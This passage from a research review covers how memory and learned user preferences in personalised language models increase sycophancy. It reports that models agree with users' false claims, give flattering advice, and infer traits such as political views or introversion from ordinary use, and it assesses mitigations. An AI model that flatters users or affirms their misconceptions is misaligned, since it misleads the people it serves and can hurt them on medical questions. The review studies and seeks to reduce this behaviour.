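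The memory systems retrieved something even when nothing was relevant, and the models then gave a memory token, on average, more than twice as much attention as a question token. Placing comparisons before every new question would create a similar situation, because they would be present even when they are irrelevant and are usually much longer than the question.

Agreement with false statements is a fairer comparison, since a model can make this mistake with or without a memory. On these questions, GPT-4o mini's score for resisting the user's error fell from 81.0 to 38.6 with simple retrieval.

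### Do people's choices favour agreement?

The risk from comparisons depends partly on which answers people choose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers from three collections of human preferences, using only exchanges in which the user had made a claim. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. At those rates, eight comparisons would include about 2.3 choices for the more agreeable answer and 1.6 for the less agreeable one, so a model could learn very little from them about how much one person likes agreement.

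A user who chose the more agreeable answer in all eight comparisons would be unusual, and a system that adapts well would respond most strongly to that user. Such users may therefore be the most exposed to flattery.

The preference for agreement also depended on the claim and on who was choosing. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries, annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

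### The dispute over limits

Gârbacea argues for personal preferences partly because a model trained on pooled preferences serves people with minority tastes badly. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and tone gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. The annotators are also mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, so the majority's taste may come from a narrow group. Gârbacea sees adaptation as a matter of autonomy as well as usefulness, and points out that medical explanations should suit a patient's literacy and culture.

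Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. The sycophancy results count against this as a general claim, because the answer a user prefers can also harm that user. In one of her examples, some users like answers that acknowledge uncertainty and others like confident assertions, and she considers both preferences legitimate. Confidence is a matter of style when a user asks which film to watch, but an answer about whether a lump is harmless is misleading if it sounds surer than the evidence allows.

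Jain and colleagues worry more about what people lose when a model reflects their own views back to them. They argue that therapy is valuable largely because it exposes people to other perspectives, and that explaining politics only through a user's existing views could deepen polarisation. Their evidence for the second point is modest. Students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely policy explanations matched their politics. Giving the model a student's conversations made no significant difference on average, but the explanations matched more closely when the model could infer the student's views more accurately. Each step on a five-point accuracy scale added 0.20 points to the rating for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The study didn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

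A model can infer a lot about a user from ordinary use. In one study, students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their politics as somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, although they had used the chatbot for everyday tasks such as coursework and recipes. Comparisons can also suggest traits that a user never disclosed. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the system infers that someone who prefers a quiet birthday with friends to a big party is introverted, and recommends photography as a hobby. That recommendation is harmless, but the same inference could affect advice about applying for a management job.

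Singh and colleagues focused FSPO on general questions that a user might ask, whereas earlier work focused on values and controversial subjects. FSPO's win rates therefore provide no evidence about questions involving values. SynthesizeMe's results do cover such questions, because Ryan and colleagues tested it on PRISM, where many conversations are about values.

Turning personalisation off wouldn't remove sycophancy. The five models Jain and colleagues tested gave sycophantic advice 30% to 73% of the time even with no context.

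### Safeguards and how well they work

Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which keeps safety constraints the same for everyone and allows legitimate variation within them. A safety rule might cover the antibiotics example, but agreeing that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon breaks no safety rule, so the limits would also have to cover accuracy.

One such limit would let a user's choices affect only style, such as length, tone and format. This would allow the warm correction about antibiotics and rule out the false reassurance. But the limit is hard to enforce if a model interprets "supportive" as "agrees". Style preferences can also cause harm. For example, a model following the carpet user's preference for a sentence or two could leave out a warning about a drug interaction.

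#### Switching personal information off

Sun, Zhan and colleagues developed a method that decides for each question how to adjust the influence of the user's history. Let h be the model's internal state at one layer when it processes the question alone, and h′ its state when the prompt also contains the history. The difference, v = h′ − h, is what the history added. A small classifier uses h′ to estimate the probability that the history is distorting a factual answer. If the probability is above a set threshold, the method subtracts v from h′, leaving h. Otherwise, it makes a smaller adjustment towards the factual or the personal side, depending on the estimate.

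The researchers tested this on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and four ways of supplying a user's history. Accuracy on factual questions, which had ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%, rose to between 58.0% and 85.2%, while accuracy on questions that needed the history fell by at most 3.6 points. But the test questions were either trivia or requests for something in the user's past, so the classifier may have succeeded by telling the two kinds apart. The question about antibiotics needs a correct answer in the tone the user likes, and removing everything personal could produce the blunt version.

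#### Changing what the system remembers

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. The first two columns of figures show how often the model switched to the answer the user's misconception favoured, and the last shows accuracy on a separate test of remembering conversations:

| Change to Mem0 | Moral questions | Science and medicine | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
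| Warn the model that memories may be misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Extract memories from the assistant's replies too | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Replace the memories with a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Keeping more of the context worked better than a warning and didn't reduce recall. Even with the summaries, sycophancy on moral questions was about twice the 6.1% that Bensal and colleagues measured with the original conversation. For comparisons, the equivalent would be storing the topic with each preference, for example "chose warm encouragement in three questions about hobbies".

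A system also has to decide how much a stored preference matters to each new question. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts memories by whether the user would think of them in that situation. If a user likes Sichuan food, that is irrelevant to a question about the weather and may be relevant to ordering dinner, whereas being vegetarian always matters when ordering food.

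Hu and colleagues had limited success with five methods that filter or condense retrieved memories before the model answers. The stronger methods improved scores for appropriate use of memory by up to 20%, but often reduced useful recall, by as much as 8.5%. The methods that preserved recall improved appropriate-use scores by at most 6.7%. None came close to the score of a model with no memory, although that model can't personalise anything.

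#### Showing users what the system inferred

Jain and colleagues suggest showing users their memory profile in the chat window, marking which details influenced each answer, and letting them turn personalisation down. They didn't test these suggestions, and Ryan and colleagues didn't test whether users notice mistakes in SynthesizeMe's personas.

Showing users the profile would probably do more to correct wrong inferences than to stop right ones from being applied too widely. A user wrongly labelled introverted has a reason to delete the label, but one who enjoys being agreed with may recognise "prefers encouraging answers" as accurate and leave it in place. Letting that user limit the preference by subject, such as "use this for hobbies but not for health", would suit them better than only letting them keep or delete it.
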